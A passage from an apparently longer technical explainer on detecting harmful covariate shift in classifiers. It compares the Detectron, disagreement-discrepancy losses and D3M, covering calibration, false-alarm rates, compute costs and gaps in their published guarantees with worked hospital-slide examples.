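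The accuracy check should catch some of this memorising. If the new inputs come from *P*, no general pattern separates them from the training data, so *g* can disagree only by learning individual exceptions, which tends to make it worse on other inputs from *P*. If the inputs have shifted, *g* can learn a pattern that applies to them without changing its other answers. But a large network may learn 20 exceptions without losing five points of accuracy on thousands of other images, so the check may take effect too late or not at all.

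For this reason the number of training steps also needs a limit. In their software documentation, Ginsberg and colleagues list a limited computing budget alongside agreement on the training data as a necessary restriction on *g*. They advise setting the limit so that *g* disagrees with *f* on about 50% of unseen inputs from *P*. With 20 inputs, that is about ten, so a shifted set can still raise the count to 15 or 20. If *g* already disagreed on 19 of 20 inputs without shift, even a severe shift could add only one more. If it disagreed on almost none, it might have had too little training to disagree on shifted inputs either. The 50% figure is a rule of thumb, and the best value depends on the data and the learning algorithm. The limit has to be the same for the new inputs and the unshifted inputs they are compared with.

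### Other disagreement losses

The choice of loss is still open for problems with three or more classes. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) also trained rivals to *f*, but used them to calculate an upper bound on *f*'s error on the new inputs. Their rivals are linear classifiers that take *f*'s internal features or logits as input. Rosenfeld and Garg search for the rival with the largest disagreement discrepancy, which is its disagreement with *f* on the new inputs minus its disagreement on the old ones. If the search misses that rival, the bound may be lower than *f*'s actual error.

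They criticised the losses in two earlier methods. Chuang and colleagues had maximised ordinary cross-entropy in 2020. Pagliardini and colleagues had used a loss equal to −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is again the probability of *f*'s label. Neither loss is convex in the logits, so even for a linear rival, training can get stuck at a poor solution. Both can also be low while *g* still agrees with *f*. Suppose there are 100 classes, and *g* gives *f*'s label a probability of 2% and every other label just under 1%. Then *g* still predicts the same label as *f*, but the second loss is only 0.02, close to its minimum of zero.

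Rosenfeld and Garg proposed the disagreement logistic loss. If $s_c$ is *g*'s logit for class *c* and *y* is *f*'s label, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{\log 2}\log\left(1 + \exp\left(s_y - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \neq y} s_c\right)\right).$$

This loss compares the logit of *f*'s label with the average logit of the other classes. It is convex and is at least 1 whenever *g* agrees with *f*, so an average loss of 0.2 guarantees that *g* agrees on at most 20% of the new inputs. The disagreement cross-entropy, which their criticism does not cover, is also convex, and dividing it by log *K* makes it at least 1 whenever *g* agrees. But with three classes, the divided loss is never below 0.63, so it cannot guarantee an agreement rate below 63%.

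The experiments compared the three losses using the same settings and random seeds. Maximising cross-entropy produced by far the smallest discrepancies. The loss of Pagliardini and colleagues did very well on some shifts but was slightly worse than the new loss on average. This difference was statistically significant, with p-values of 0.024 on the data used for training and 0.009 on held-out data.

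When there are more than two classes, minimising ordinary cross-entropy together with either the disagreement cross-entropy or Rosenfeld and Garg's loss can fail to give the greatest possible discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a completely flexible *g*. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) reported this in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*. The problem arises for inputs that occur in both the old and the new data.

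Suppose *f* correctly labels a certain kind of slide as tumour, and that kind is, after weighting, 0.8 times as common in the old data as in the new. Disagreeing on these slides gains 1 on the new data for every 0.8 it loses on the old, so the best *g* should disagree. But the combined loss with the disagreement cross-entropy is lowest when *g* assigns a probability of 44% to tumour and 28% to each of the other two classes, so *g* still predicts tumour. With three classes, *g* agrees when it should disagree whenever the ratio is between 0.5 and 1. With ten, the range is 0.11 to 1. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss has narrower ranges, 0.75 to 1 with three classes and 0.56 to 1 with ten.

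To fix this, Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − *p*), which depends only on the probability *p* that *g* gives to *f*'s label, not on how *g* divides the rest. Their proof that this loss always leads to the greatest discrepancy has a gap. It assumes that *f*'s label can be the most likely one only if its probability is above 50%, which is true for two classes but not for three. In the example above, the new loss is also lowest when tumour has 44%. The loss is the same whether the other 56% all goes to benign, so that *g* disagrees with *f*, or is split into 28% and 28%, so that *g* agrees. The formula is also algebraically the same as the earlier loss of Pagliardini and colleagues, at least as Rosenfeld and Garg write it.

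The table shows the three losses for four possible outputs of *g* when *f* says tumour.

| Tumour / benign / healthy | Does *g* disagree? | Disagreement cross-entropy | Rosenfeld and Garg | −log(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% / 33% / 33% | No | 1.11 | 1.02 | 0.42 |
| 40% / 59% / 1% | Yes | 2.57 | 2.63 | 0.51 |
| 1% / 98% / 1% | Yes | 2.31 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 1% / 49.5% / 49.5% | Yes | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

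All three losses are higher for the second output, which disagrees with *f*, than for the first, which agrees. Only the disagreement cross-entropy is also high for the third, where *g* is confident in a different answer.

The experimental evidence on −log(1 − *p*) is mixed. Marchant and colleagues repeated Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments with the original code and got the opposite order, with −log(1 − *p*) leading to the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of model and shift. They also compared it with the disagreement cross-entropy inside the Detectron, using decision trees and all five grades of the heart disease data, with 500 repetitions. Replacing the disagreement cross-entropy with −log(1 − *p*) raised the probability that a random shifted batch gives stronger evidence of shift than a random unshifted one. The probability rose from 82% to 91% with 10 patients per batch,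 from 91% to 98% with 20, and from 99.5% to 100% with 50.

One possible reason for the improvement is that the losses treat the classes other than *f*'s label differently during training. The disagreement cross-entropy pushes these classes towards equal probabilities, while −log(1 − *p*) raises each one's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable alternative tends to pull ahead and overtake *f*'s label. But the direct comparison covers only one small data set.

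For two classes, the disagreement cross-entropy, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss and −log(1 − *p*) are the same up to a constant factor, so the choice between them does not affect the Detectron's results on Camelyon17 or the two-class version of the heart disease data. It could affect the results on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and is the only other data set on which Ginsberg and colleagues tested the Detectron.

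## From disagreement rates to a test with a fixed false-alarm rate

If *g* disagrees with *f* on 12 of 20 new slides, this alone is not evidence of a shift, because *g* was trained to disagree on those slides. The simplest remedy is to count disagreements only on slides *g* has never seen. Ginsberg and colleagues start from a design that splits the new inputs in half, trains *g* to disagree with *f* on one half, and then counts its disagreements on the other half and on unseen inputs from *P*.

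Suppose the new hospital has sent 20 slides. After training on ten of them, *g* disagrees with *f* on six of the other ten, but on only one of ten unseen slides from the training hospitals. If *P* equals *Q*, the seven disagreements are equally likely to fall on any seven of these 20 test slides. There are 77,520 ways to choose seven slides out of 20, and 2,220 of them include at least six from the new hospital. The p-value is therefore 2,220/77,520, or 2.9%, which is low enough for an alarm at the 5% level. This is the one-sided form of Fisher's exact test. If *g* disagreed on five of the new hospital's slides instead of six, the p-value would be 7.0%, and there would be no alarm.

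The false-alarm rate of this test does not depend on how well *g* was trained, and it does not exceed 5%. A large network may memorise contrary answers for its ten training slides, but the test does not count those answers. Poor training can still make the test miss a shift.

### Theorem 1 and its limits

Ginsberg and colleagues prove a more general result, their Theorem 1, for a *g* tested on *n* unseen inputs from each distribution. If *P* equals *Q*, the probability that *g* disagrees with *f* more often on the new inputs than on the old ones is at most

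$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - 4^{-n}\binom{2n}{n}\right).$$

The bound follows from symmetry. Without shift, the two counts are equally likely to be the higher one, so the new count is higher in half of the cases that are not ties. Ties are rarest when *g* disagrees on half of all inputs, where their probability is $4^{-n}\binom{2n}{n}$. For *n* = 10, this is 17.6%, so the bound is 0.41. If *g* disagrees on only 10% of inputs, ties are more common, and the new count is higher 34% of the time.

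The theorem supports treating more disagreement on the new inputs as a sign of shift. But raising an alarm whenever the new count is higher could cause false alarms in up to 41% of unshifted batches. More data would raise this bound towards one half, because ties become rarer as *n* grows, and it is already 0.46 for *n* = 50. The rule also ignores the size of the difference, so two disagreements against one would count as much as six against one. Fisher's test takes the size into account, so it can keep false alarms below 5%.

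### Why splitting wastes small samples

Splitting leaves fewer new slides to count. Suppose *g* disagrees with *f* on 10% of inputs from *P*, as estimated from thousands of unseen old slides, and on 30% of inputs from *Q*. These are the same rates as in the earlier example of unsure answers, where 20 slides gave a power of 76%. With only ten slides, an alarm at the 5% level requires at least four disagreements, and the power falls to 35%.

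This comparison assumes that *g* is equally good in both cases, but splitting also halves the new data that *g* learns from. To disagree on slides outside its training set, *g* must learn a pattern that they share with its training slides, such as a response to the unfamiliar stain. Ten slides may be too few for that, especially since all ten together have less weight in training than one old slide. *g* might then disagree on all ten of its training slides and on none of the ten held-out slides, even though the shift is real.

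### The Detectron's calibration runs

The Detectron avoids the split. It trains *g* on all the new inputs and counts disagreements on those same inputs. This inflates the count, so Ginsberg and colleagues measure how high the count gets when there is no shift. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of |*Q*| unseen inputs from *P*, train an ensemble to disagree with *f* on it, and record the disagreement rate.
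2. Repeat this 100 times with different samples, always starting from the same *f*.
3. Take the 95th percentile of the 100 recorded rates as the threshold.
4. Run the identical procedure on the new inputs, and raise an alarm if their disagreement rate exceeds the threshold.

The documentation by Ginsberg and colleagues describes the disagreement rate in a calibration run as a measure of how underspecified *f* is on its training domain, meaning how much another classifier can disagree with *f* there while still fitting the training data. An alarm means that such a classifier can disagree with *f* more on the new inputs than is usual on the training domain.

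For |*Q*| = 20, the 100 calibration runs might give these counts:

| Disagreements out of 20 | 7 or fewer | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 9 | 11 | 16 | 19 | 17 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

When the counts are sorted from lowest to highest, the 95th is 14, so the threshold is 14 out of 20, or 70%. The test raises an alarm if *g* disagrees with *f* on 16 of the new slides, but not if it disagrees on 14. A disagreement rate of 70% may still seem high to someone who has not seen the calibration runs.

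This works because, without shift, the run on the new slides is one more run of the same kind as the 100 calibration runs, so its disagreement count is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 101. The p-value is one plus the number of calibration runs with at least as much disagreement, all divided by 101. Sixteen disagreements give 2/101, or 2.0%, and 14 give 8/101, or 7.9%.

Steps 1 to 3 do not use the new slides, so the hospital can complete them in advance if it knows how many slides a batch will contain. A threshold for 20 slides is not valid for 50, because the weight of each new input in training depends on |*Q*| and a network can memorise contrary answers more easily for a small set than for a large one.

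### The entropy variant

A disagreement rate records only whether any *g* changes the most probable class. If *g* lowers the probability of tumour from 95% to 55%, this does not count, although *g* has moved most of the way towards the other answer. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore also propose a statistic based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. Let $\bar p_c(x)$ be the average probability that the ensemble gives to class *c* for input *x*. The entropy is

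$$H(x) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} \bar p_c(x) \log \bar p_c(x).$$

With two classes, average probabilities of 95% and 5% give an entropy of 0.20, and 60% and 40% give 0.67. The maximum is log 2, or 0.69, at 50% each. Entropy is high when the classifiers predict different classes, and also when each one gives both classes similar probabilities.

This version keeps one entropy value for every input instead of one rate for the whole batch. It compares the values for the new inputs with those from the calibration runs using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, as black box shift detection does. Suppose 45% of the calibration slides have an entropy below 0.4 but only 10% of the new slides do, a gap of 35 percentage points at that value. With 20 new slides and 2,000 calibration values, a gap of about 30 points is significant at the 5% level by the ordinary formula.

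That formula assumes that the values are independent, but the 20 values from one run come from the same ensemble. If training goes further than usual in one run, most of its 20 entropies rise together, so a wide gap can occur by chance more often than the formula predicts. To correct for this, the operator can compare each calibration run's entropies with those of the other 99 runs and record the p-value. An alarm is justified if the p-value for the new slides is below the fifth percentile of these 100 p-values.

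The usual two-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can also raise an alarm when entropies are unusually low, which could happen if the new slides were all clear cases on which *g* cannot disagree with *f*. The disagreement version would not raise an alarm for such a batch, since only high disagreement rates trigger it.

### How close the false-alarm rate is to 5%

With a finite number of calibration runs, the threshold is only an estimate. Suppose the statistic is continuous, so there are no ties, and the 100 runs are independent. If the threshold is the 95th smallest value, a new run exceeds it when it ranks among the top six of 101, which happens without shift with probability 6/101, or 5.9%. Using the 96th smallest value would lower the average false-alarm rate to 5/101, just under 5%.

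The 5.9% false-alarm rate is an average over many possible calibrations, but a hospital calibrates once and uses the same threshold for every batch. The rate varies between calibrations with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. About 6% of calibrations produce a threshold with a false-alarm rate above 10%, twice the intended level, and the hospital would not know if it had one of these. With 1,000 runs, the average falls to 5.1% and the standard deviation to 0.7 points, but calibration takes ten times as long.

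Ties between disagreement counts matter when batches are small. In the example with 20 slides, only three of the 100 runs exceed the threshold of 14, so the false-alarm rate is probably below 5%. If a count equal to the threshold also triggered an alarm, seven runs would trigger one. A batch of ten slides allows only 11 possible disagreement rates, so the difference between "above" and "at or above" can be even larger.

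The 5% false-alarm rate also applies to each batch separately. A hospital that tests 20 unshifted batches at exactly this rate should expect one false alarm on average and has a 64% chance of at least one. Operators who test every week therefore need a lower rate per batch or a rule for what to do after a single alarm.

### Identical training and unseen data

The argument about ranks requires the run on the new inputs to differ from the calibration runs only in where the inputs come from. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore use the same learning rate, ensemble size and stopping rule for both. The accuracy check ends some runs after fewer epochs than others, but this does not bias the test as long as the same rule applies every time. Allowing ten epochs on the new slides after calibrating with five, however, would raise the disagreement rate even without any shift. Adjusting the settings after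 seeing the result for the new slides causes the same problem unless the test is calibrated again.

As in the split-data design, the false-alarm rate is correct even if *g* is poor. If every *g* fell far below the accuracy limit, the new run would still be equally likely to take any place in the ranking when *P* equals *Q*. The limit matters for detecting shifts and for interpreting an alarm.

The calibration inputs must be new to *f* and must not belong to the data on which *g* learns to be accurate. Otherwise *g* would be trained both to label a slide correctly and to contradict *f* on it. These goals conflict because *f* is usually right on its training data, and accuracy has the greater weight. *g* would then disagree less on the calibration slides than on unseen ones, the threshold would be too low, and batches without any shift would trigger alarms. The slides used for the accuracy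 check should also be separate from the calibration inputs, because disagreement on them would lower the measured accuracy and end training early.

How the inputs arrive can also matter. The first 20 slides from a hospital may come from only four patients, while a random calibration sample of 20 may come from 20 different patients. Slides from one patient resemble each other, so *g* may be able to contradict *f* on all of them in the same way. The disagreement rate would then vary more from batch to batch than it does in the calibration runs, even if the patients at the two hospitals were alike. Building each calibration sample from all the slides of a few patients would remove this difference.

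### Repeated samples from a small pool

The 5.9% figure assumes that every calibration run uses fresh data. For the heart disease data, Ginsberg and colleagues had only about 120 held-out patients from *P*. A hundred separate samples of 50 would require 5,000 patients, so the runs had to reuse patients. Two random samples of 50 from a pool of 120 share about 21 patients on average, and each patient appears in about 42 of the 100 runs.

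The overlap makes the runs more alike than fresh samples would be, and they all share whatever is unusual about the pool. If *f* happens to be hard to contradict on these 120 patients, every calibration run has a low disagreement rate, and the threshold is too low for other patients from the same hospitals.

A simpler statistic shows roughly how large the problem is. Suppose the test used the average of one independent measurement per patient, such as blood pressure, and each run drew patients from the pool of 120 without repeats. Even with unlimited calibration runs, the average false-alarm rate would be about 15% instead of 5% with 50 patients per batch, and about 8% with 20. The false-alarm rate for the disagreement rate could be higher or lower, because the disagreement rate is not a simple average and every patient in the batch influences *g*. More runs cannot solve the problem, but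 it can be solved with a larger pool, such as CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, from which samples of 50 rarely overlap.

The same issue affects D3M, which draws its rivals at random from a learned distribution instead of training each one. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) calibrate it with 1,000 samples drawn with replacement from one held-out set, so an input can appear more than once in a sample. For each sample, they record the highest disagreement rate among 5,000 rivals. When they compare D3M with other tests, they set the threshold at the 90th percentile of these rates, for a significance level of 10%. They use the same settings in calibration and deployment. If the 1,000 samples were independent and there were no ties, the false-alarm rate would be 10.1% on average, with a standard deviation of about one percentage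 point.

In practice, some calibrated monitors missed the target. Nguyen and colleagues measured each monitor's false-alarm rate on further unseen data from *P*, repeated the whole process until ten monitors had a rate below 10%, and left the others out of their results. They also found that D3M can overfit its threshold to the held-out set when the sampling temperature, which controls how random the rivals' predictions are, is too high. In the extreme case, the monitor raises an alarm for every batch, shifted or not.

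They advise hospitals to make the same check before deployment. If the false-alarm rate is too high, they suggest using more calibration samples or looking for better settings. The check also makes sense for the Detectron, but it needs many batches to be reliable. With 100 independent unshifted batches, a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 10% would fail the check about 55% of the time by producing at least ten alarms. More calibration samples help if the threshold is noisy, but not if the held-out set is too small or unrepresentative.

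### Harmless shifts are not part of the calibration

Ginsberg and colleagues state the null hypothesis in two ways. The first is that *P* equals *Q*, which their presentation slides also use. The second is that *Q* lies in the region where *f* generalises, which would include harmless shifts such as the digits rotated by 30 degrees. The calibration supports only the first, because every calibration sample comes from *P* and the procedure never measures how much disagreement occurs under harmless shifts.

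A harmless shift can therefore raise the alarm rate above 5%. Suppose the new slides have a slightly different stain that *f* handles without any loss of accuracy, but the stain makes it a little easier to train a *g* that is wrong. If this adds two disagreements to every count in the table above, 15 of the 100 runs exceed 14 disagreements, up from three runs. Finding out how often this happens on real data requires experiments with harmless shifts. The alarm rate may also fall below 5% if the new slides are clearer than the old ones.

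Nguyen and colleagues claim a broader guarantee for an idealised version of D3M, which finds the rival with the most disagreement exactly. They call a shift non-deteriorating if no classifier that is accurate enough on *P* disagrees with *f* more often on *Q* than on *P*. For any such shift, they give an upper bound on the false-alarm rate of

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,O\!\left(e^{-n\epsilon_0^2 + d}\right),$$

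where α is the significance level, *n* the number of training inputs, *d* the VC dimension of the function class, and ε₀ a safety margin between the error measured on the training data and the true error. The second term is small only if *n* is much larger than *d*/ε₀². With a margin of one percentage point and a VC dimension of 10, that means well over 100,000 training inputs, and for a large neural network it means far more than anyone has.

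Even with unlimited training data, the bound does not hold for every batch size. Suppose *f* errs only on one kind of slide, which makes up 10% of the old slides and none of the new ones. *f* has ten rivals, all of which correct this error. Each rival also wrongly contradicts *f* on its own separate tenth of the new slides, made up of kinds that never occur among the old ones. Every rival then disagrees with *f* on 10% of the old slides and 10% of the new ones, so the shift is non-deteriorating by the definition, and *f* is right on all the new slides.

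In a batch of 20 old slides, the ten rivals always disagree with *f* on the same slides, so the alarm threshold at the 5% level is again five, with a false-alarm rate of 4.3%. In a batch of 20 new slides, each rival disagrees on different slides. The test uses the rival that disagrees most, and at least one of the ten reaches five disagreements about 40% of the time.

The proof does not account for this case because it derives an upper limit for the calibration threshold and then uses it as a lower limit. The problem disappears in large batches if every rival disagrees with *f* clearly less often on *Q* than the rival that disagrees most on *P* does there. In small batches, the highest disagreement count also depends on how many ways there are to disagree with *f*, and a shift can increase that number without making any rival disagree more often.

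## What the test costs to run, and how D3M avoids retraining

At its default settings, one Detectron test requires training 101 ensembles, 100 for calibration and one for the new inputs. Each ensemble contains up to five classifiers trained to disagree with *f*, so the test trains at most 505 classifiers for one batch size. On CIFAR-10, Ginsberg and colleagues trained each of these classifiers for up to ten epochs, for a total of at most 5,050 epochs, about 25 times the 200 they used to train *f*.

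The table shows *f*'s training and the upper limits for the test on their three data sets. An image counts once for each time a network trains on it.

| | Training *f* | Calibration for one batch size | Each new batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | 10 million images | 250 million images | 2.5 million images |
| Camelyon17 (ResNet-18) | 1.5 million patches | 250 million patches | 2.5 million patches |
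| Heart disease (boosted trees) | 5 seconds | 42 minutes | 25 seconds |

On Camelyon17, testing one batch of 20 slides can take more training than *f* itself did, because *f* needed only five epochs. The times for boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, are based on the assumption that a rival takes no longer to train than *f*, which took less than five seconds.

In practice, the test often takes less computation, because a rival stops training early if it loses more than five points of accuracy, and an ensemble is complete as soon as its rivals have disagreed with *f* on every input.

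### Work before deployment and work for each batch

The developer can finish the calibration runs before *f* goes into service. After that, each batch requires only one more ensemble, or up to five trainings. Each new batch size requires another 100 calibration runs, so a hospital that wants to test batches of 10, 20 and 50 slides needs 300 runs, with up to 1,500 trainings. Replacing *f* with a new version invalidates all the thresholds, because they depend on how easily a rival can disagree with *f*.

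The calibration runs are independent, so a computing cluster can run them in parallel. But the classifiers within an ensemble have to train one after another, because each trains on the inputs that the earlier ones left over. Extra machines can therefore shorten calibration greatly but speed up the test of a new batch much less.

Operators with little computing time can use fewer calibration runs. With 19 runs and an alarm only when the new batch exceeds all of them, the average false-alarm rate is 1/20, or 5%, if there are no ties. This needs at most 100 trainings instead of 505, but the threshold is less reliable. About 14% of 19-run calibrations give a false-alarm rate above 10%, compared with about 6% of 100-run calibrations. Training one rival per run instead of five also saves time, but Ginsberg and colleagues recommend ensembles in their software documentation because ensembles increase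 the test's power.

### How much training is enough

Training each disagreeing classifier for less time may reduce computation the most. In their longer run comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, Ginsberg and colleagues measured how well the disagreement rate separated shifted from unshifted sets as training continued, across 100 repetitions.

After ten training batches, a randomly chosen shifted set almost always had a higher disagreement rate than a randomly chosen unshifted one. The average gap between the rates did not peak until about 50 batches.

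If every run needed only ten batches of 512 images, all 101 runs together would process about 520,000 images. That is roughly 5% of the number processed in training *f*, and far below the limit in the table.

This estimate may be too optimistic for other uses, because the experiment covered only one shift and 100 inputs per set. A test with 20 inputs may need more training to separate shifted from unshifted data equally well. An operator cannot repeat the experiment without shifted data, but the calibration runs are enough to apply the rule of thumb of stopping when rivals disagree with *f* on about half of the unshifted inputs.

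### Tests that need only forward passes

Black box shift detection requires almost no computation beyond running *f*. The hospital already needs a forward pass for every slide, which calculates the network's output once without changing its weights. The test only compares the resulting probabilities with saved ones. For CIFAR-10 and Camelyon17, Ginsberg and colleagues compared against the probabilities for 1,000 held-out inputs. With ten classes, this means storing 10,000 numbers, which can be reused for batches of any size.

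Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that the Detectron needs more computation than this, but consider it similar in that respect to deep ensembles, deep-kernel MMD and H-divergence. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained from scratch with different random seeds. Their ensemble of five for CIFAR-10 took 1,000 epochs to train, a fifth of the Detectron's limit for calibration, and then needs only forward passes. H-divergence is closer to the Detectron, with three autoencoders in each of 101 runs, or up to 303 trainings.

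"A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift" argues that the added computation is justified where a failing model can do serious harm, as in healthcare or the justice system. A hospital that tests one batch a week can easily wait 25 seconds for boosted trees, but training even one ensemble per batch may be too slow for a large network that processes a new batch every minute.

### The need to keep the training data

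Each Detectron run also needs labelled data from *P*, to keep *g* accurate and to check that it is. The fourth hospital would therefore have to store slides and diagnoses from the other three, or send its own slides to the developer for every test.

Nguyen and colleagues look for another method because the test needs continued access to the training data. Privacy rules may not allow indefinite access to identifiable patient data, and small devices may lack the storage or computing power. A fixed subset of the training data might be enough, but the Camelyon17 experiments did not test this, since they drew a new random sample of 50,000 patches from the full set for every epoch.

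After deployment, black box shift detection needs only the saved probabilities for held-out inputs, although Nguyen and colleagues write that shift tests in general depend on training data at that stage. They also describe an earlier method, by Yu and Aizawa (2019), that needs no training data after deployment. It gives one network two output layers and trains them to differ on unfamiliar inputs, so monitoring takes only a forward pass. But this training changes the network's decision boundaries and can make it less accurate.

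### How D3M works

D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) draws random predictions from one network that has learned a distribution over its own outputs, so it doesn't have to train disagreeing classifiers for every batch. The procedure has three stages.

The first stage is training. The network has two parts: a feature extractor, which can be most of an ordinary ResNet, and a last layer that turns the features into logits. An ordinary last layer gives each class a single logit. D3M uses a variational Bayesian last layer, which gives each logit a normal distribution instead. For an input *x*, the list of logits *z* follows

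$$q(z \mid x) = \mathcal{N}\left(\mu(x), \operatorname{diag}(\sigma^2(x))\right),$$

where $\mu(x)$ contains the means and $\sigma(x)$ the standard deviations. A wide distribution indicates that the network is unsure of the logit. "Variational" means that these simple distributions approximate a more complicated one that is too hard to calculate.

For a training input with correct label *y*, training maximises

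$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \operatorname{softmax}(z)_y\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right].$$

The first term increases with the probability of the correct label. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the logits' distribution is from the starting assumption *p*, a standard normal distribution, and discourages extreme or overly certain logits. In their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied this second term by 10 or 100 divided by the number of training inputs, so it has little influence when there are many inputs.

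The deployed model *f* averages over the possible logits. Its probability for class *y* is

$$\bar p_y(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\operatorname{softmax}(z)_y\right],$$

and its answer is the class with the highest average. Suppose that the tumour logit exceeds the healthy logit by 3. If this gap is fixed, *f* gives tumour a probability of 95%. If the gap has a mean of 3 but a standard deviation of 4, the probability is only about 75%.

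The second stage is calibration. The developer draws *m* held-out inputs, with replacement, and records *f*'s answer $\bar y_i$ for each. D3M then generates *K* sets of alternative labels. For input *i* in set *k*, it draws logits, converts them to probabilities and draws a label with those probabilities:

$$z_i^{(k)} \sim q(\cdot \mid x_i), \qquad p_i^{(k)} = \operatorname{softmax}\left(z_i^{(k)}/\tau\right), \qquad \hat y_i^{(k)} \sim \operatorname{Categorical}\left(p_i^{(k)}\right).$$

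The number τ is the sampling temperature. The disagreement rate of each set is the share of inputs whose drawn label differs from *f*'s answer, and D3M keeps the highest rate among the *K* sets:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{1 \le k \le K}\,\#\{i : \hat y_i^{(k)} \ne \bar y_i\}.$$

With *K* = 5,000, the 1,000 calibration samples give 1,000 maximum rates, and their 90th percentile is the threshold at the 10% level.

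In the third stage, deployment, D3M calculates φ in the same way for *m* new inputs and raises an alarm if φ is at or above the threshold. The values of *m*, *K* and τ stay the same as in calibration because, for example, drawing more sets would raise the maximum even without any shift.

### What the sampled labels measure

Nguyen and colleagues present sampling from the Bayesian layer as a substitute for the idealised D3M's exact search among classifiers accurate enough on *P*. Their theorems cover only the idealised version. They hope that most of the sampled classifiers are accurate, but acknowledge that some may not be.

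The published procedure departs further from the ideal version, because a set of sampled labels does not come from a single classifier. The paper and its web page both describe drawing logits separately for each of the *m* inputs, from independent distributions. To sample a classifier, D3M would have to draw one set of last-layer weights and use it for the whole batch. With separate draws, two identical slides can receive different labels in the same set, whereas an ordinary classifier would give them the same label.

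Sharing one draw of weights across the batch would not fully solve this, because D3M also draws each label at random. Two identical slides would have the same probabilities but could still receive different labels.

With separate draws, the probability that a sampled label differs from *f*'s answer for input *i* is

$$u_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(\cdot \mid x_i)}\left[\operatorname{softmax}(z/\tau)_{\bar y_i}\right].$$

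At a temperature of 1, this is one minus the probability that *f* gives its own answer. If *f* calls a slide a tumour with 90% confidence, each sampled label has a 10% chance of being different. Apart from random variation in the sampling, the disagreement rates depend on the inputs only through these values. At this temperature, D3M therefore tests whether *f* has become less confident. Nguyen and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for all their data sets except Camelyon17. There they used 2, so the values measure confidence after the probabilities have been flattened.

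Suppose *f* is 90% confident on each of 20 slides. A sampled set contains two disagreements on average, but the highest count among 5,000 sets is usually eight. If *f*'s confidence falls to 80%, the average rises to four and the highest count is usually 11 or 12. None of these sets has to come from a rule that is accurate on the old slides.

The statistic can closely follow *f*'s confidence. In a simpler version of the earlier example, *f* is exactly 60% confident on 10% of the old slides and completely certain on the rest. In a batch of 20, at least one of the 5,000 sets almost always contains a different label for every unsure slide, so the maximum disagreement count is the number of unsure slides. The threshold, which is the 90th percentile of this count without shift, is four. Since D3M also raises an alarm when the count equals the threshold, its false-alarm rate is 13% instead of the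 intended 10%.

The Detectron can use information that D3M lacks. If *f* is confidently wrong about slides with an unfamiliar stain, training may still produce a rival that contradicts *f* on those slides and remains accurate on the old ones. D3M can detect the problem only if the Bayesian layer's confidence also falls. This makes D3M more like black box shift detection, which also relies on the model's output probabilities. Unlike that test, D3M responds mainly to lower confidence, and would miss a change in the proportions of healthy and tumour slides if *f*'s confidence stayed the same.

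The sampled labels depend only on the values of $u_i$, so they cannot contain more information than those values. A test could instead average $u_i$ over the batch and avoid the sampling noise. Nguyen and colleagues do not compare against this simpler test, so their experiments do not show whether taking the maximum over 5,000 sets has any advantage.

### What temperature does

The original sampling produced too little disagreement because only the last layer is random, and most of the sampled logits gave the same top class as *f*. To make the labels more varied, Nguyen and colleagues drew them from the probabilities instead of always taking the most probable class, and allowed a temperature above 1 to flatten the probabilities.

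If the tumour logit exceeds the healthy logit by 3, a label drawn at temperature 1 differs from *f*'s prediction 5% of the time. At temperature 2, the gap shrinks to 1.5 and the label differs 18% of the time. At very high temperatures, every class becomes almost equally likely, whatever the input.

A high temperature can ruin the false-alarm rate. With ten classes, a label drawn nearly uniformly differs from *f*'s answer about 90% of the time. For a batch of 20 inputs, about one set of labels in eight therefore disagrees with *f* on all 20, and 5,000 sets almost certainly include at least one that does. Every calibration sample then has a maximum disagreement rate of 100%, which becomes the threshold. Every new batch also reaches 100%, so D3M always raises an alarm.

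With two classes, the problem is less extreme but still serious. At a very high temperature, the maximum count for 20 slides is at least 18, the 90th percentile, in 63% of batches. Those batches trigger an alarm with or without a shift.

In these two examples, the statistic no longer depends on the inputs, so a larger or more representative held-out set would not help, even though Nguyen and colleagues call the problem overfitting to the held-out data. Requiring φ to exceed the threshold would prevent the constant alarms, but the test still could not distinguish shifted batches from unshifted ones.

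### Where D3M's cost goes

For each new batch, D3M needs one forward pass per input, which the hospital already has to run. It then draws 10,000 lists of logits per input, half to estimate *f*'s average probabilities and half to generate the alternative labels. These draws involve only the last layer and take little time compared with training a network. The device running the monitor needs to store the network and the threshold, but no training data. A developer can calculate thresholds for many batch sizes in advance.

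Nguyen and colleagues report that all of D3M's work before deployment took under five minutes for the heart disease data, under ten for CIFAR-10 and under an hour for Camelyon17. They do not give times for the Detectron on the same machines, so it is uncertain how much time D3M saves.

These times do not include the work of finding good settings. D3M is sensitive to its settings, and Nguyen and colleagues searched for them separately for each experiment and batch size. For Camelyon17, they used graphics processors with at least 80 GB of memory to fit the largest networks in the search. They looked for settings with a consistently low false-alarm rate on unshifted data and a high detection rate on shifted data. To check the detection rate, a hospital needs data from a shift it already knows is harmful, and settings that work for that shift may not work for the next one.

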